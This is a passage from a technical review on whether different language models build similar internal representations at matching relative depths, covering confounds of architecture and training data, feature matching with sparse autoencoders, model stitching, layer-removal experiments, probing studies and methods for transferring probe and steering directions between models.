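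Shang and colleagues did not compute mutual k-NN or CKA, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the texts, the averaging or the measure. Researchers could find out with a fairly small experiment on a single pair of models, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, by running all eight combinations of two kinds of text, two ways of choosing the activation and two measures.

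## Does the shared sequence come from architecture, training data or the task?

Separately trained language models have a lot in common, so a shared sequence of activations could have several causes. Most models learn the same task, predicting the next token. Their training texts overlap because developers collect many of them from the same public web pages. The models also share a basic design in which every layer adds a small change to a residual stream.

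To tell these causes apart, researchers would have to change one and keep the others fixed. If the shared texts are the cause, for example, models trained on the same texts should match well even if their designs differ, and models of the same design should match poorly if their training texts differ. These comparisons are hard to make with existing models because those from different developers usually differ in many ways at once.

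### Similar ends can produce a diagonal

On the simplest sceptical account, the models need not share any steps in their middle layers. Both start from the same words and end close to the same prediction, so their first layers should match, and so should their last layers. Because activations change gradually in between, the scores in the affinity matrix will be high at two corners and fall off gradually around them, which already produces a kind of diagonal.

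Suppose two models have three layers each. In both models, the first layer arranges the texts in one way (E) and the last layer in another, unrelated way (O). The middle layer is an equal mixture of E and O plus a private part, which has nothing in common with the other model. We can treat each arrangement as a vector, where E and O have length 1 and the private part has squared length p. The cosine similarities between the two models are then

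middle with middle = 0.5 / (0.5 + p)

middle with first or last = 0.5 / √(0.5 + p)

| Private share of the middle layer | Middle with middle | Middle with first or last | Average on the diagonal | Average elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (p = 0) | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| 50% (p = 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 75% (p = 1.5) | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.24 |

The diagonal has the higher average in every row, even when most of the middle layer is not shared between models. Comparing averages on and off the diagonal, as Wolfram and Schein did, therefore can't rule out this account. Their block bootstrap can't either, because scrambling the matrices removes the resemblance between the ends along with all the other structure.

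The account predicts that if middle layers have a large part specific to each model, they should agree less across models than the first and last layers do, and their best matches should be the other model's first or last layer. On web text, Wolfram and Schein instead found that middle layers agreed about as well as early and late ones, and that the best matches stayed close to proportional depth. The remaining version is the one in the first row, in which middle layers agree only because they are mixtures of the shared first and last layers.

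Results on random strings count against that version. Early layers resembled late ones on these strings, so any mixture of E and O should also agree across models, but the middle layers did not agree. That version would therefore need a reason why the middle layers are pure mixtures on web text but mostly specific to each model on random strings. It seems more likely that random strings lack whatever the middle layers represent in real text. Still, random strings are very unlike most training text, so models may process them in unusual ways.

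A more direct control would take each middle layer's table of squared distances between texts, subtract whatever a regression can predict from the first and last layers of both models, and compare the remainders across models. If the middle layers are only mixtures of the first and last layers, the remainders should be unrelated. If the remainders still matched best at similar relative depths, similarity between the models' first and last layers could not fully explain the shared sequence.

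### Replacing attention

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) provides the cleanest test of architecture. It compares Pythia 160M, a transformer with 12 layers, with Mamba 130M, a state-space model with 24. The models differ mainly in their type of layer, since both have activations with 768 numbers, split text into the same tokens, and were trained on the Pile, a large public collection of English text.

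Wang and colleagues compared the models with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation x as a sum of a few features from a large collection:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i, dᵢ is the direction it adds, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training makes the reconstruction x̂ as close to x as possible, with a penalty on the total strength of the features, so most features are zero for any given token. The active ones often have a recognisable meaning, such as a feature in Pythia that responds to the phrase "more or less". The researchers trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features for every layer of both models.

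Features from different models are easy to compare because each has one strength per token. Wang and colleagues ran Pythia and Mamba on a million tokens. For each Pythia feature, they searched all 24 layers of Mamba for the feature whose strength correlated most closely with it. For reference, they also compared the Pythia features with those from a second Pythia model trained from a different random seed, and with those from new autoencoders for the same Pythia model. The second comparison shows how much of the mismatch comes from the autoencoders.

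| Pythia's features compared with | Average best correlation, small models | Average best correlation, 2.8B models |
|---|---|---|
| New autoencoders for the same model | 0.806 | 0.878 |
| A second Pythia model | 0.725 | 0.847 |
| Mamba | 0.681 | 0.792 |

In the small models, switching to a second Pythia lowers the average by 0.081, and switching from there to Mamba lowers it by another 0.044. In the larger models, the drops are 0.031 and 0.055. Replacing the attention layers therefore has about as large an effect as retraining the model, although the second 2.8B Pythia appears to be an earlier release and may differ in more than its seed. Random features that are active equally rarely would have less than a 1% chance of averaging above 0.196.

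The matching features also appear at similar relative depths. A feature at layer 3 of Pythia is most likely to have its match around layer 6 of Mamba, and one at layer 6 around layer 12. The method doesn't force this, because it searches all of Mamba's layers. In the reverse direction, the matches near the start are slightly out of proportion, with the first seven layers of Mamba tending to match the first three of Pythia instead of the first three and a half. As with Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's pair, Mamba's 24 layers have about as many parts as Pythia's 12, so this doesn't test models with really different depths.

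Simple features account for much of the high average. Wang and colleagues report that feature pairs with a correlation near 1 usually respond to single tokens, such as a particular prefix or punctuation mark, while more complex features mostly score between 0.3 and 0.8. Two models that read the same tokens will almost inevitably represent them. The effect of architecture also varies. The average was only 0.61 when Wang and colleagues compared Pythia with RWKV, a recurrent model that carries a fixed-size memory from token to token.

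Wolfram and Schein's study of 24 models also includes two that depart from the standard transformer. One is Falcon Mamba, and the other is Mixtral, which routes each token through a selection of feed-forward networks. Both passed the test for diagonal structure when compared with every other model. This is weaker evidence about architecture than the comparison between Pythia and Mamba, because the study didn't hold the training texts fixed. The test is also lenient for Falcon Mamba, which has 64 layers. When it is compared with a 32-layer model, the diagonal band covers about half of the matrix.

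### Joining models of different designs

If two models of different designs have similar activations at some depth, it should be possible to run the first layers of one and continue in the other. Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) tried this in *NinaXander* with instruction-tuned versions of Pythia 6.9B and RWKV 7B. They left both models unchanged and trained an adapter, a small network that converts activations between them. The conditions were favourable, because both models have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, use the same tokens, and were trained on the Pile before instruction tuning.

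The joined models could answer questions from ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions on which guessing gives about 25%.

| First layers | Remaining layers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 of Pythia | None | 65.3% |
| All 32 of RWKV | None | 61.8% |
| 5 of Pythia | 27 of RWKV | 62.2% |
| 5 of RWKV | 27 of Pythia | 59.6% |
| 17 of Pythia | 15 of RWKV | 57.5% |
| 17 of RWKV | 15 of Pythia | 48.6% |
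| 5 of Pythia | None (straight to the output step) | 26.8% |

Five layers of Pythia perform very poorly on their own (last row), so RWKV's layers must be able to use the converted activations. However, the adapter was trained only on short instruction texts, and the joined models do much worse on other material. On Wikipedia articles, the model with five Pythia layers has a perplexity of 45.0, compared with 16.2 for Pythia and 11.3 for RWKV (perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better).

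Kotama and colleagues joined only layers with the same number, so the experiment can't show that these layers match better than others. Their direct comparison of the activations suggests that they don't. Across all 1,024 pairs of layers, linear CKA averaged 0.05 for layers with the same number and 0.03 for the rest. Only 2 of RWKV's 32 layers had the Pythia layer with the same number as their best match, while 14 had Pythia's first layer and 12 had its last. Kotama and colleagues conclude that the adapter's training created the correspondence between same-numbered layers.

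The best matches fall at the two ends, as the sceptical account predicts when middle layers are mostly specific to each model. This is the clearest evidence for that account, and it comes from two models with the same pretraining texts. But all the scores are so low that the best match may mean little, and a few unusually large values can dominate CKA. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also compared individual tokens, but they used mutual k-NN and found a diagonal between Pythia and Mamba. Applying mutual k-NN to Kotama and colleagues' pair would show whether the difference comes from the measure or the models.

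A joined model's success is also limited evidence that the two models represent the same information, because a flexible enough adapter can learn to translate between activations that have little in common. Kotama and colleagues cite work by Smith and colleagues, who joined networks trained on entirely different material, such as images and recordings of birdsong. But Kotama and colleagues also point out that even a linear map with an added constant, fitted on other text, predicted about half of the variation in the other model's activations.

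### A design choice that changes how layers relate

Architecture can affect how layers relate to each other even when a model keeps attention. *Common Origins, Divergent Destinations* (2026) follows six models from four families through training and compares the weights of neighbouring layers. Early in training, the feed-forward weights of neighbouring layers come to share their dominant directions. This alignment starts at the output and spreads back towards the input.

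Pythia and BLOOM then keep the alignment, while OLMo 2 and TinyLlama gradually lose it. The paper attributes this difference to the non-linear step in the feed-forward part. Pythia and BLOOM apply a smooth function called GELU to each neuron. OLMo 2 and TinyLlama use SwiGLU, which computes two sets of values and multiplies them, so that one set gates the other. But with only four model families, the effect of this choice is hard to separate from the effects of other differences, such as the training texts.

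These results concern the weights inside each model, so they don't directly show whether different models have similar activations. The early alignment might be connected to the shared sequence, since Pythia's similarity to Mamba also appears early, after about 4% of training. Alignment that starts at the output would also fit an explanation based on the task, because the training signal comes from the prediction. But if models needed this alignment to share a sequence, GELU and SwiGLU models should match poorly after training.

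### Families and the geometry of truth

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) provides some evidence that different language models don't develop similar activations at similar relative depths. It compared 14 small models from six families, with up to about 3 billion parameters, on pairs of true and false statements that differ in one content word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". The statements covered 33 kinds of facts, including people's mother tongues and countries' official languages.

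The comparison works much like RSA, with kinds of facts in place of texts:

1. For each pair, subtract the last token's activation in the false statement from its activation in the true one.
2. For each kind of fact, find the main direction of these differences.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between every two of the 33 directions, which gives 528 numbers per model.
4. Correlate these numbers between two models.
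5. Divide by √(r_A × r_B), where r_A and r_B are the correlations each model reaches with itself on new samples of statements.

The last step allows for noise. If one model's results correlate at 0.80 across repeats and the other's at 0.90, the measured correlation between the two models would be only about 0.85, even if their underlying arrangements were identical.

All 91 pairs of models agreed after this correction, with an average score of 0.798. At most 15 pairs come from the same family, and no pair scored above 0.983. Even if all 15 had scored 0.983, the pairs from different families would still average 0.76. A shared developer and training recipe therefore can't explain most of the agreement.

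Phi-2's average agreement with the other models is 0.830, one of the highest values in the study, although it uses GELU and most of the others use gated feed-forward layers. Phi-2 also runs its attention and feed-forward layers in parallel instead of in sequence. Neither difference seems to prevent a shared sequence of activations.

Model family does not predict the scores very well either. Qwen 2.5 1.5B has an average agreement of 0.762 with the other 13 models, while the larger Qwen 2.5 3B averages 0.855. Gemma 2 2B scores 0.779, but its instruction-tuned version has the lowest score in the study, 0.670. Vicidomini also tested whether the agreement comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. If it did, distilled models should have the highest scores, but two models trained without distillation ranked above both distilled families.

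The shared arrangement is absent before the first layer, where the 528 numbers are all identical, because the method uses the activation at the full stop that ends every statement, and before the first layer that activation contains no information about the preceding words. The layers therefore have to construct the arrangement at that position, but they could do so partly by copying in the vectors of earlier words. For example, several kinds of facts have languages as their answers, and their directions may be similar for that reason alone.

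Vicidomini also found that true and false statements are easiest to separate in the middle layers, which is hard to explain if those layers only mix the first and last ones. He measured how well a single direction separates the statements, as the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. This probability is 0.5 before the first layer and peaks between about 36% and 63% of the way through the model. It then falls in nine of the ten models with figures for the three layers after the peak. In TinyLlama, for example, it falls from 0.748 to 0.574. However, Vicidomini compared each model at its own peak, so he didn't test whether the arrangements match at equal relative depths.

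### Which causes remain confounded

The available comparisons change some of the possible causes but leave others in place.

| Comparison | What differs | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: two small Pythia models | Random starting weights, order of the training texts | Design, texts, tokens, task |
| Wang and colleagues: Pythia and Mamba | Type of layer, starting weights | Texts, tokens, task, residual stream |
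| Kotama and colleagues: Pythia and RWKV | Type of layer, part of the instruction data | Pretraining texts, tokens, task, depth, residual stream |
| Vicidomini: TinyLlama and Llama 3.2 | Training texts, number of layers | Basic design, task |

The largest gap in the evidence concerns training data. Both comparisons involving models that replace attention use models trained on the Pile, so the models' agreement could come from the shared texts. TinyLlama comes closest to being the same design trained on different data. Vicidomini describes it as identical to Llama apart from its training data, although it has 22 layers and the two Llama models in his study have 16 and 28. Its arrangement of truth directions has an average agreement of 0.817 with those of the other 13 models, so different texts don't prevent a match. But TinyLlama's and Llama's training sets probably both contain a lot of ordinary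 web text.

The same study found a difference in how TinyLlama and Llama process the statements. Vicidomini replaced the gate values in the three layers after the peak with their average over each pair of statements. This made truth easier to read in all three models, with gains of 0.113 in TinyLlama but only 0.028 and 0.056 in the two Llama models. The training texts or the difference in depth could explain why TinyLlama gained more.

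A cleaner experiment would train the same architecture on two sets of texts with nothing in common, such as English web pages and Chinese ones. The resulting models would still be hard to compare, because every measure requires texts that both can process. Researchers could use translations, but these lowered the scores in Wolfram and Schein's study even though many of the models there had learned from several languages.

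The basic design is also hard to rule out as a cause, because all the models in the table have a residual stream. Replacing attention changes what a layer adds to the stream, but the layer still adds to a running sum. The mathematical results on very deep networks don't separate design from training data either, since Chizat's proof assumes the same training examples as well as this additive design.

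The evidence on the task is mixed. Shang and colleagues found a diagonal between vision models, so a diagonal doesn't require next-token prediction. But the pattern broke down between the early language models BERT and XLNet, possibly because of XLNet's unusual training task. The task is also hard to separate from the data, even in principle, because changing the texts changes what the model has to learn. For example, a model has to learn different regularities to predict the next token of computer code than to predict the next token of a news article.

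## Do similar activations mean that models compute in the same way?

A match between two layers can mean that they hold similar information, that they arrange texts similarly, or that the two models use the layers' contents similarly. Mutual k-NN, CKA and the other similarity scores measure how similarly the layers arrange texts. Probes and learned maps test whether the information is there. None of these methods shows how later layers use it.

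### Information, arrangement and use

Suppose two models judge whether film reviews are favourable. At some layer, both have the same activation for each review, made up of the review's number of positive words and its star rating. Model A then classifies a review as favourable if it has at least two positive words, and model B does so if it has at least three stars.

| Review | Activation in both models | Result in A | Result in B |
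|---|---|---|---|
| "Wonderful, moving and funny. Five stars." | (3, 5) | Favourable | Favourable |
| "Dull. One star." | (0, 1) | Unfavourable | Unfavourable |
| "Great cast, great music, great waste. One star." | (3, 1) | Favourable | Unfavourable |

Every similarity score between these two layers would be perfect, and the models would also agree on most ordinary reviews, even though they use different information. An intervention that set the star rating to zero would expose the difference, because it would change some of B's results but none of A's.

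Models can also compute in the same way without arranging texts similarly. For example, a copy of A could make the first number 100 times as large and have the next layer divide it by 100. The copy would follow the same rule and give the same results, but the third review's nearest neighbour would be the first review instead of the second. So a similar arrangement is neither sufficient nor necessary for models to compute in the same way. To find out how models use their layers, researchers have to change something inside them and measure the effect on the output.

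### Four stages of inference

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) either removed one layer, so that the residual stream continued unchanged to the next, or swapped two neighbouring layers. They did this throughout four GPT-2 and four Pythia models with 12 to 48 layers.

The models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. Removing a middle layer did little damage, and swapping two middle layers did even less. Removing the first layer was catastrophic in every model. Changes near the end were also harmful, although swapping the last two layers left the GPT-2 models' predictions largely unchanged.

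Lad and colleagues combined these results with measurements on 16 models from five families and proposed that language models work in four stages.

| Stage | Proposed function | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Join the pieces of words and names | Early attention concentrates on nearby tokens, and models can't cope without the first layer |
| Feature engineering | Work out properties such as the meaning of an ambiguous word | Probes for word meaning do best in middle layers, where predictions are still uncertain |
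| Prediction ensembling | Turn these properties into candidates for the next token | From about the midpoint, more neurons raise the probability of particular tokens |
| Residual sharpening | Remove unlikely candidates | In the last few layers, neurons that lower the probability of particular tokens outnumber those that raise it |

For the first stage, they looked for attention heads (the separate units in a layer's attention part) that join word pieces. They compared 16-token sequences whose last four tokens formed one word, such as "shenanigans", with sequences that didn't end in such a word. In one head at layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B, the word's last token drew most strongly on the word's first token. The other sequences didn't show this pattern.

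Two measurements together provide evidence for the second stage. Probes for detecting whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences were most accurate in the middle layers. The logit lens still gave very uncertain predictions in the early and middle layers. The models therefore seem to represent word meanings before they use them to predict the next token.

The third stage may explain why models still work when a layer is removed. If neurons in many layers push towards the same tokens, no single layer is essential. For the fourth stage, Lad and colleagues ran a block of five layers twice. When the repeated layers came from the second half of a model, its final predictions were more confident than the unchanged model's, as one would expect if these layers sharpen a prediction.

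Not all of these stages scale with a model's depth. Neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens begin to appear around the midpoint of all 16 models, at about layer 6 in the shallowest and layer 24 in the deepest, which supports comparing models by relative depth. But the layer that every model needs in order to work is always the first, which is 8% of the layers in the shallowest model and 2% in the deepest.

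The swapping experiment also limits what we can conclude from an exact match between layers. If a model works almost as well with layers 20 and 21 swapped, it hardly matters which of the two better matches a layer in another model.

Two models can go through the same four stages and still compute differently, because their middle layers may build different features and their late neurons may promote different tokens. Lad and colleagues add that the boundaries between stages are approximate, that several stages can occur in one layer, and that individual tokens may not follow the average pattern. They also changed "a framework" in their earlier abstract to "a hypothesis" in the abstract of the conference version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2025).

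### Later work on the stages

The first stage has held up best. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, copied activations between runs of Llama 2 7B on paired inputs to find which parts of the model join English word pieces. They traced the process to layer 1, where attention carries a signal from the earlier pieces to the last one, and the feed-forward part combines it with the last piece's own vector. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) reports that some aspects of the process can be seen in a model's weights without running any text.

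Wolfram and Schein suggested that parsing the input might take 15 to 20 layers in any model. If joining word pieces takes only about one layer, it can't explain a long one-to-one match between early layers, and most of those 15 to 20 layers would have to do something else.

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) describes the later stages differently. It reports that early layers already favour very common tokens as a first guess, and later layers replace most of these guesses once they have more context. It also reports that models settle on function words such as "of" in earlier layers than content words and facts. At 40% of its depth, a model could therefore be nearly finished with one token and far from finished with the next, so assigning the whole layer to a single stage would be misleading.

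The outline may also be too general to be informative about language models in particular. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) draws an analogy between the four stages and networks that make predictions from tables of data, which also build up features, turn them into predictions and then adjust the predictions. If networks trained on tables fit the same outline, two language models could share it without having much else in common.

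### Four phases in the arrangement of texts

Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models*, also found four phases, but measured how quickly the arrangement of texts changes. At each layer, they linked every text to the four texts with the nearest last-token activations and looked for holes in the resulting network.

Suppose text A is linked to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, but A is not linked to C, and B is not linked to D. The four texts then form a ring with a hole. If A and C become neighbours at the next layer, their link divides the ring into two triangles. The method treats triangles as filled in, so the hole disappears. Gardinazzi and colleagues used zigzag persistence, a technique from topology, to follow each hole from the layer where it appears to the layer where it vanishes. A hole that lasts for many layers indicates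 that the texts around it keep their relative positions.

In the early layers, many holes appear and soon vanish, so the texts are rearranging quickly. Holes that form in the middle layers tend to last longest. The texts then shift only slightly until the last two or three layers, where they rearrange quickly again.

The main comparison covers Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. All four have 32 layers, so similarities between them could reflect either relative depth or layer number. Gardinazzi and colleagues also found qualitatively similar curves for the deeper Llama 2 13B, Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B. This fits relative depth better than layer number, but all the deeper models are Llamas.

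They also removed five neighbouring layers at a time and tested the models on Winogrande, a common-sense test with two options per question. Without early layers, the models did little better than guessing. Removing layers after the middle had little effect on accuracy, but removing the last few lowered it. The position of the dispensable layers agrees with Lad and colleagues' results.

The phases are weaker evidence of similarity than a diagonal of shared neighbours. Gardinazzi and colleagues counted the holes in each model separately, so two models could have the same number of long-lived holes even if those holes involve entirely different texts. The models reorganise texts at similar rates, but possibly in different ways.

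Some of the early rearrangement doesn't require coherent text. When Gardinazzi and colleagues shuffled the tokens within each text, short-lived holes appeared about as often as without shuffling, but holes in the second half of the model became less persistent.

### Similar activations and different reasoning

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) argue that models represent problems similarly but reason about them differently. They gave 800 problems, split evenly among mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations, to 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They compared the models' activations at the last token of each problem, mainly with linear CKA.

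They also trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether its answer would be correct. They divided each model at the first layer where such a probe did better than chance, and called the earlier layers "pre-decision" and the later ones "post-decision".

| What they measured | Result |
|---|---|
| CKA on hard problems (at most 4 of 14 models correct) | 0.897 |
| CKA on easy problems (at least 10 of 14 correct) | 0.830 |
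| CKA before correctness becomes readable | 0.875 |
| CKA after correctness becomes readable | 0.274 |
| Accuracy of a correctness probe on another model | 66% |
| Answers that change when the probe's main directions are removed | 1.5% |

Usama and Chang infer from the first two rows that models converge most on the problems they fail. But the difference in CKA between hard and easy problems varies by subject. It was 0.110 for science, 0.084 for misconceptions and 0.007 for everyday situations, but reversed for mathematics, at −0.122. The simple average of these four is 0.020, much less than the 0.067 for all problems together. Part of the overall difference may come from the mix of subjects among hard and easy problems, since CKA is sensitive to coarse distinctions between kinds of text.

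The size of the CKA scores is also hard to interpret. With only 201 hard problems and a width of 3,072, isotropic noise would score about 0.94. The baseline for real activations is probably lower, but Usama and Chang don't report one computed by shuffling the problems. Mutual k-NN, which largely avoids this issue, also gave a higher score for hard problems (0.645) than for easy ones (0.584).

The drop from 0.875 to 0.274 looks like stronger evidence of different reasoning, and 89 of the 91 pairs of models showed a drop of more than 0.40. But the drop is hard to reconcile with the same paper's average CKA of 0.917 for deep layers. The division into two parts may explain the discrepancy. If correctness becomes readable at 20% of the depth in one model and 70% in another, their "post-decision" parts cover very different ranges. The average similarity between layers from these ranges could then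 be low even if layers at the same relative depth agree well.

All these activations also come from the end of the problem, before the model has written anything, so they can't show whether models differ while working through a solution.

The results on correctness don't settle the matter either. Always predicting the more common outcome would be right 62.9% of the time, and the transferred probe gained only about three percentage points over that baseline. A probe can also predict correctness without detecting any reasoning. If a model solves 80% of science problems and 20% of mathematics problems, a probe that only detects the subject will be right 80% of the time.

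In that case, the model may not need the probe's information to find an answer, and removing that information would change few answers however the model reasons. The 1.5% in the table also comes from only five of the 800 problems, the ones that all 14 models solved. When Usama and Chang included problems that at least ten models had solved, the share of changed answers rose to 5.5%.

The comparison with untrained models is the best evidence against inferring shared computation from similar activations. Models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864 with each other, compared with 0.612 for the trained models. Mutual k-NN was also higher for the untrained models, at 0.592 compared with 0.435. Untrained models can't solve the problems, so high similarity doesn't require any learned computation in common. One likely reason for their similarity is that random layers still mix the vectors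 of a problem's words, so problems with similar wording stay close together.

However, this doesn't show that trained models reason differently. Training could replace a resemblance based on wording with one based on meaning, which could score lower because it is more complex. A single average also doesn't show how similarity changes with depth. An affinity matrix for two untrained models of unequal depth would be the useful control for the diagonal.

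### From grammar to meaning in a larger model

If computation scaled evenly with depth, a larger model would process the same properties of a text in the same order and at the same relative depths as a smaller one. A common version of this idea is that early layers process grammar and later layers process meaning. *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models* (Bogdan, 2025) examined this version in Llama 3.2 3B (28 layers) and Llama 3.3 70B (80 layers), using linear classifiers and regressions trained to predict properties of short texts from each layer's activations.

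In the smaller model, more complex information was easiest to read in later layers. Features of a single object, such as whether an apple is edible, were easiest to read in layers 2 to 7, relations between two objects in layers 8 to 12, and analogies such as "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken" in layers 10 to 15.

Grammar did not clearly come first. Past, present and future tense were easiest to tell apart in layers 3 to 5, where features of objects were already readable. The distinction between simple and perfect tense grew clearer up to layer 14 and stayed clear after that. Bogdan regards his results on grammar as inconclusive.

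In the larger model, relations and analogies were easiest to read in layers 12 to 16 and layers 25 to 33, with a dip in between. The second peak, at 31% to 41% of the model's depth, falls within the smaller model's peak for relations, at 29% to 43%. The first peak, at only 15% to 20%, is closer to the smaller model's peak by layer number than by relative depth. A researcher who used relative depth to locate the smaller model's peak in the larger model would have found the second peak but missed the first.

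The best depth also depends on where the information occurs in the text. Bogdan added about 100 words of filler after the target sentence and read the activation at the last word. The target sentence's properties were still readable, but in deeper layers than before, and were most readable around layer 35 of the larger model.

The models also differed in what individual attention layers add to the residual stream. In the second half of the larger model, layers alternated between adding a lot of information about relations and analogies and adding little. Mostly the same layers added a lot in every experiment. In the smaller model, the pattern was not consistent. Comparisons of activations can easily miss this kind of specialisation because the residual stream sums the layers' outputs, so after two layers it contains both contributions, regardless of which layer made which.

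Bogdan tested only two models. The larger one was also instruction-tuned, so the double peak may not be due to size. His classifiers also show only where information is readable, not where the model uses it.

### Which layers matter when models recall their training text

*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2026) compares depth profiles with an intervention. The study examined 20 models from the Pythia, OpenLLaMA, StarCoder and OLMo series. A passage counted as memorized if a model, given 32 tokens from its training data, reproduced the next 32 exactly.

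One study replaced each attention head's output with the average output of the other heads in its layer and measured how much of a memorized passage changed. It averaged these effects within each layer to get a profile of how important each layer was, then rescaled the profiles for the number of layers and compared them across models.

The profiles were very similar within a family, with a score close to 0.9 among Pythia models of different sizes. Three successive versions of OLMo also had similar profiles. Profiles were less similar between families, and StarCoder, which was trained only on code, differed most. Chen and colleagues conclude that the training recipe determines where memorization takes place and that there is no universal structure.

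The difference between families may partly come from the texts, because each family had to recall passages from its own training data. Even within one model, different kinds of text depend on different heads. In Pythia 12B, the most important fifth of the heads for one kind of text overlapped by 15% on average with those for another kind, when chance alone would give 11%. For two passages of the same kind, the overlap was 68%. (Overlap here is the number of heads in both groups as a share of the heads in either.)

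A fairer comparison of Pythia and OpenLLaMA would use passages that both had memorized. If their profiles still differed, differences in the texts could not be the reason. Until that comparison is made, a profile measured in one model is a good guide to other models in its family, but it may not apply to other families.

### Inferences from a matching depth

Suppose layer 16 of a 32-layer model matches layer 40 of an 80-layer model from another family. By these layers, both models have probably joined most word pieces, and each would probably still work fairly well without its matching layer. Lad and colleagues' results also suggest that both models are beginning to turn the information they have computed into a prediction.

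Assuming that a particular property is most readable at both layers is riskier, given the second peak in Llama 3.3 70B. The match alone is not a good reason to expect that corresponding attention heads or neurons perform the same computation, or that the models would make the same mistakes. Evidence for a shared computation would have to come from an intervention that has the same effect in both models, such as adding a direction found in one model to the activations of the other.

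## Can a direction found in one model be used at the same depth of another?

Researchers can't add a direction from one model directly to another's activations, because the two models' coordinates don't correspond and often differ in number. They first fit a map between the models on one set of inputs. They then use the map to transfer a direction that wasn't used to fit it, and test whether that direction works in the second model. The direction may be a steering vector, which changes the output, or a linear probe.

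Using a direction from one model in another is a more demanding test than a similarity score, because the direction has to be useful in the receiving model. But a success is evidence about depth only if the researchers also tried layers at other depths. If mapping a direction from layer 16 of a 32-layer model to layer 40 of an 80-layer model works, mapping it to layer 60 might work just as well.

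### Fitting a linear map and a rotation

Suppose each activation in models A and B consists of two numbers. We run four texts through both models and subtract each model's average activation from its activations.

| Text | Activation a in model A | Activation b in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (−3, 0) |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (3, 0) |

The usual way to fit a linear map W is ridge regression, which minimises

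Σᵢ ‖W aᵢ − bᵢ‖² + λ‖W‖²

The second term penalises large entries. A map between two models of width 4,096 has about 17 million entries, so without a penalty it could easily fit chance patterns in the sample.

1. Multiply each text's two activations together and add up the results: M = Σᵢ bᵢaᵢᵀ. In the example, M has the rows (0, −6) and (2, 0).
2. For the linear map, correct for how much A's activations vary in each direction: W = M(Σᵢ aᵢaᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹. With λ = 0, W has the rows (0, −3) and (1, 0), and it fits all four texts exactly.
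3. For the rotation, compute the Procrustes map: split M into UΣVᵀ and drop the stretching factors in Σ, which gives R = UVᵀ. Here R has the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), a turn by 90 degrees.
4. Multiply the new direction by W or R. The direction (1, 1) becomes (−3, 1) under the linear map and (−1, 1) under the rotation.

The rotation cannot reproduce B's threefold stretch along one axis, but its result still points in roughly the right direction (the cosine similarity of the two results is 0.89). Because a rotation can correct fewer differences between models, its success is stronger evidence that their geometries are similar.

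*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) explains that probes need a different rule from steering vectors. A steering vector is a change in the activation, so the map from A to B carries it over directly. A probe turns an activation into a score. To use A's probe on B, we have to express A's activation in terms of B's, which means multiplying the probe by the transpose of the map from B to A. In the example, a probe that adds up A's two numbers becomes (−1/3, 1) in B, while the steering vector (1, 1) becomes (−3, 1). Under a rotation, both become (−1, 1).

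### The Jacobian lens

The largest of these tests, in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026), uses directions that each promote a single word. The directions come from the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026 in work on Anthropic's Claude models. For any layer and word, the lens gives the direction that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, immediately or later in the text.

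A model has an output vector for every word in its vocabulary. It scores a word by taking the inner product of this vector with the last layer's activation. The Jacobian lens traces the output vector back to an earlier layer:

1. Measure how much each number in the last layer's activation changes when each number at the earlier layer changes slightly. These rates of change form a matrix called the Jacobian.
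2. Add up the Jacobians for the current token and all later ones, then average over tokens and texts. The result is a single matrix J for the layer.
3. Multiply the transpose of J by the word's output vector u, which gives the direction v = Jᵀu.

For example, suppose J has the rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), and the output vector for "dog" is (1, 1). Then v is (1, 3). Raising the second number at the earlier layer by 0.1 raises the score of "dog" by about 0.3, while raising the first by 0.1 raises the score by about 0.1.

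Murphy and Brostow computed these vectors in 23 language models from five families (Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3), with 160 million to 32 billion parameters. In each model, they measured the cosine similarity between every pair of 1,456 English words. They used unbiased CKA to compare these tables of similarities between models at the same relative depth. The average CKA over 207 pairs of models from different families rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 at 87% of the depth.

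Some of this agreement doesn't depend on the layers at all, because the models' output vectors are already alike.

| What Murphy and Brostow compared across families | CKA |
|---|---|
| Jacobian-lens vectors at the first layer | 0.50 |
| Jacobian-lens vectors at 87% depth | 0.78 |
| Output vectors alone | 0.64 |
| Jacobian-lens vectors with re-initialized layers but trained output vectors | 0.57 |
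| Jacobian-lens vectors at 87% depth, after removing what word statistics predict | 0.72 |
| Jacobian-lens vectors with shuffled word labels | 0.002 |

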